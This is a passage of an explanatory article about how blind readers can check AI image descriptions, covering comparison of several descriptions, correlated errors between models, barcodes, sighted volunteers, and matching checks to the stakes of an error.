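The second row leaves out flags for opinions and irrelevant comments. It counts a flag as right if the claim was false or if nobody could verify it from the picture. Participants made far more correct flags when they could compare descriptions. The share of flags that were right rose from 78% to 88%, but this could easily be chance because the figure for single descriptions is based on only 23 flags.

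Chen and colleagues describe the increase from 0.53 to 2.62 as a 4.9-fold improvement in people's ability to identify unreliable claims. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because nine descriptions contain more errors than one. If only the sixth description calls a sofa a bed, a person who hears a single description may never hear that error, and so have no chance to flag it. A stricter test would measure what share of the errors in one description people catch, with and without the other eight.

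The reasons people gave are more convincing than the totals. With a single description, 13 of the 24 flags were for a lack of detail and five were for cautious wording. One participant found the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's lyrics very reliable because it lacked words like "perhaps", although the chart was among the pictures whose descriptions had the most factual errors. When participants had nine descriptions, about 95% of their flags were for inconsistencies. Comparing descriptions therefore gave them a better cue than detail or confident wording, which can be misleading.

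Inconsistency between descriptions can also mislead readers. One participant flagged a correct claim about Romania because only some descriptions of a map mentioned the country. The models had described different parts of a crowded map. A summary should therefore separate contradictions, such as 6 mg and 8 mg, from details that only some descriptions include.

Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred getting variations to a single description, and 11 liked the summary best. Thirteen found the full list too much to take in. At 300 words a minute, nine descriptions of 100 words each take three minutes to hear, and the listener has to remember the first while listening to the ninth.

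Lower trust was appropriate for these pictures, but the study included no easy pictures, so it can't show whether people would also come to distrust good descriptions. Suppose an aid leads readers to flag 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. If half of all claims are false, 94% of the flags will be right. If only 5% are false, as might be true of clear photographs, 46% will be right. Readers would then waste time on false alarms, and some would stop using the aid or doubt descriptions they could have relied on. A developer should test the aid on an ordinary mix of photographs and count the true claims that people reject as well as the errors they catch.

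### Why agreement is not proof

One participant in the study felt "pretty secure" about anything all the models agreed on. That would be reasonable if the models made mistakes independently. Three models that are each wrong on 10% of questions would then all be wrong on only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and they would give the same wrong answer even less often.

But suppose that half of each model's errors are shared, so that all three give the same wrong answer on 5% of questions. If the other errors are independent, the models agree on about 86% of questions, and nearly 6% of the agreed answers are wrong, compared with 10% of a single model's answers and about 0.1% of agreed answers if all errors were independent. The reader can't tell which situation applies, because the summary is the same in both.

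Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

share accepted by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept 1%. In one of their tests, the researchers found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family, which would raise this to 4.2%. The average for models from different families was 0.26, which would give 3.3%. With a second model from the same family that accepts only 5% of false claims, and a correlation of 0.36, both accept 2.9%.

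The researchers' measurements support this. In pairs from the same family, both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% in pairs from different families. The order reversed when the researchers read the models' internal states in another way. They tested open models on written statements, so the percentages don't apply to photographs. Still, a developer choosing a second model should give more weight to its accuracy on blind people's pictures than to which company made it.

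*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that models share visual errors. It tested five leading models on pictures of familiar things that had been altered, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird. The models got every question right on the original pictures, but on the altered ones 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version. A reader who compared the models' answers about the altered logo would often have found them agreeing on three stripes. The pictures were artificial and the models are from 2025, but packaging can cause a similar problem when a manufacturer sells a new flavour or strength in a familiar design.

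Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but someone who hears conflicting answers can't tell which one is right. How often every model fails depends on the task. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models in one comparison failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while in another comparison at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate science questions.

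Two apps may also be less independent than they appear. Be My AI and ChatGPT, for example, have both used OpenAI's models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when a Llama vision model and a related text model were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no safer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed hard science questions that students had put to GPT-4.1, with each question asked 50 times. In 77% of cases, at least four-fifths of the answers agreed, and in almost half of those cases the majority answer was wrong.

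Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes a committee of vision-language models that came first in three of four languages in a September 2026 contest to mark the invented parts of model answers. It found that the models tended to disagree where human annotators did. An app could therefore warn the reader when models disagree. When they agree, it should say "All three models read this as 6 mg" and never "confirmed".

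An app can also look for contradictions within a single model, a check that Gorbett and colleagues studied with pairs of opposite statements. It could ask in one conversation whether the strength on the label is 6 mg, and in another whether it is 8 mg. If the model answers "yes" both times, at least one answer is wrong, and the app can tell the reader so without knowing the true strength. If the model consistently chooses 8 mg, this check finds nothing, even if that is wrong.

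### Checks that bring in other evidence

Some aids let blind readers question a description, explore the photograph or use evidence from outside the photograph. Running a second model on the same photograph adds little if both models misread a label in the same way.

Blind readers can check a description by asking follow-up questions. In *ADCanvas* (2026), a blind man was editing an AI-written audio description of a cooking video when an assistant told him that the cakes had been baked in a microwave. The script didn't mention a microwave, so he asked whether one was visible at that point. The assistant replied that it wasn't, and that the cooking instructions appeared as text a few seconds later. This worked because he asked where a specific piece of evidence was.

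Asking "Are you sure?" is a weaker check, since a model may change a right answer or repeat a wrong one. A participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was a white cane. It was, but Be My AI kept calling it a hiking pole.

People also can't ask about things they don't know are there. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind and low-vision people questioned a sighted researcher, who played an AI assistant, about 3D models and then recreated the models in clay. They formed a general impression but had trouble specifying changes because they had missed features they hadn't thought to ask about. Similarly, a person who doesn't know about the pharmacist's sticker won't ask what is on it.

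ImageExplorer lets people move a finger over a picture on a touchscreen and hear what is at each point. The University of Michigan, where researchers developed the app, describes two layers: the main parts of the picture, and smaller details that the user can open within each part. Sounds guide the finger, and the app reports progress so that the user doesn't miss anything. If a caption says a man is skateboarding but the user finds a stage and a microphone, they have good reason to doubt the caption. Kim, Oskiper and colleagues note that exploring pictures this way made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did.

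The university also says that ImageExplorer allows independent verification, but this is an overstatement because AI also labels the parts of the picture. *ImageAssist* (2023), which offers tools to make touch exploration easier, notes that exploring by touch gives people a sense of control but takes a lot of effort. Touch exploration suits a family photograph or a diagram better than a medicine label, where a single digit can be critical.

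Alharbi and colleagues' participants disagreed about whether an app should report its confidence. One said that a low score for a scanned letter would save time because they would know to find someone to read it. Another doubted that an app could calculate its accuracy without the original document to compare against. That doubt is reasonable, since models' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated. A plain warning can still help. MacLeod and colleagues found that captions stressing the chance of error, rather than the chance of being right, encouraged people to blame the caption when it didn't match the tweet. A third participant in Alharbi's study made a more practical suggestion, to mark where in the document the uncertain text is. The reader could then photograph that part again or ask a person about one line instead of a whole page.

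When the wording matters, an app should read text exactly as printed, mark any gaps and keep its own explanation separate. One participant's app turned "10/01" into October 1st, when the form meant 10 January. If it had read out the characters as printed, the participant could have noticed that the date was ambiguous. Participants were also good at correcting raw errors such as "dot corn" for "dot com", or "Heetos" for Cheetos, but a modern model will often tidy up such text before the user hears it, which removes the evidence of a misreading. Exact text won't reveal a 6 misread as an 8, and a model can invent a quotation, so the app should compare the text with the output of ordinary text-recognition software.

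**Barcodes.** A barcode leads to a database entry for the product, so the result doesn't depend on how a model interprets the packaging. One interviewee in Sakib and colleagues' study scans the barcode on a can of beans first, then checks whether the AI also describes the can as beans. But finding a barcode by touch is hard. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study spent about six minutes looking for the barcode on a drink from a Mexican shop, and Seeing AI then failed to recognise the product. An ordinary product barcode also doesn't give the expiry date or a pharmacist's instructions.

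Blind readers can check a description with a sighted person. When the AI is "acting weird" about a document or money, another of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees hangs up and calls a human volunteer. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of a blind woman looking for a stain on a blanket, first with an AI voice agent and then with an experienced sighted assistant over the phone. Unlike the agent, the sighted assistant responded to what appeared on the video without waiting for a question. The comparison covers only one woman and one task. Guided Vision now gives some directions of this kind, so the difference may already be smaller.

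The app should make it as easy as possible to ask a person to check a description. With the user's permission, it can send the photograph and the detail in doubt, such as the strength printed on a medicine box, so that the user doesn't have to start again. The volunteer should read the label before learning what the AI said, because people who already know an answer tend to agree with it. For a bank letter, the app should offer to cover the account number or connect the user to trained staff instead.

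### Choosing a check by stakes and time

No one has time to check everything. The choice depends on what an error would cost and how soon the person has to act.

| If the description is wrong | Seconds to decide | Several minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A small nuisance, such as opening the wrong tin | Feel or shake the object, or accept the answer | Scan the barcode |
| Lost money or embarrassment, such as posting the wrong photograph | Ask someone nearby, or wait | Compare several descriptions, then ask a friend about any conflict |
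| Injury or illness, such as taking the wrong dose | Don't act on the description alone | Hear the exact text, scan the barcode, then ask a pharmacist or another person who can read the label |

A barcode on the box of tablets could confirm the drug and perhaps its strength, but not the pharmacist's instruction to take them with food. The app should read out the words on the sticker and then offer a call. Someone who takes the same tablets every month could have a sighted person check the box once and put a braille label on it, so nobody has to repeat the check each morning.

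If an answer contains a dose, an allergen or a date, an app can automatically check it with a second model and mention the result only when the two models disagree. Generating nine descriptions of every shirt would add delay and cost, and would send the picture to several companies for little benefit. Users should be able to turn extra checks on or off, because the app can't always tell what matters. For example, a shirt's colour may be unimportant on most days but matter before a funeral.

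### Who should do the checking

Blind readers currently do most of the work of checking descriptions. Someone who asks ten questions a day and checks three of the answers, at two minutes each, spends more than 36 hours a year checking, about a working week. Alharbi and colleagues treat this checking as skilled labour and question whether blind people should have to do it. One of their participants made the same point about reporting errors to developers, saying that it takes "a lot of mental energy" and that they wanted proper pay for it.

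Developers can take over part of the checking. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) proposes that one AI agent write an answer for a blind user and that others check its facts and remove vague instructions before the user hears it. This would save listening time, but the proposal is untested, and the agents may make the same errors. If they disagree about a fact and settle on one version, the app should still report the disagreement, because such warnings helped people in Chen and colleagues' study.

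Whoever produced the material is often best placed to check its description. A drug company, for example, knows the strength of its tablets without needing a photograph. *Beyond Alternative Text* (Dall'Acqua and Kortemeyer, 2026) argues that authors, publishers and institutions should prepare and review a detailed description of each scientific document once, so that each blind reader doesn't have to repeat the work. The paper's prototype stores descriptions and data for a small model on the reader's laptop to search. It isn't ready for this use, because its automatic checks confirm that the files are consistent but not that the values are right, the small models gave some wrong or incomplete answers, and no blind people have tested it.

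*Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) advises treating AI descriptions of figures only as a first pass when the underlying code is missing, because nobody can fully verify them from the figure alone. If a laboratory publishes its code and data, a blind scientist can check a chart directly. Similarly, a pharmacy could supply its instructions as text that a screen reader can read, and a bank could send an accessible statement instead of a scanned letter.

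Nobody can prepare a description of every tin in a cupboard or every photograph from a friend, so readers will always need ways to check descriptions for themselves. Developers should pay for most of that checking by funding the computing and access to people it requires. They should also treat the time users spend checking as a drawback when comparing versions of an app. If a new version makes slightly fewer errors but asks users to confirm every answer, it may give them more work.
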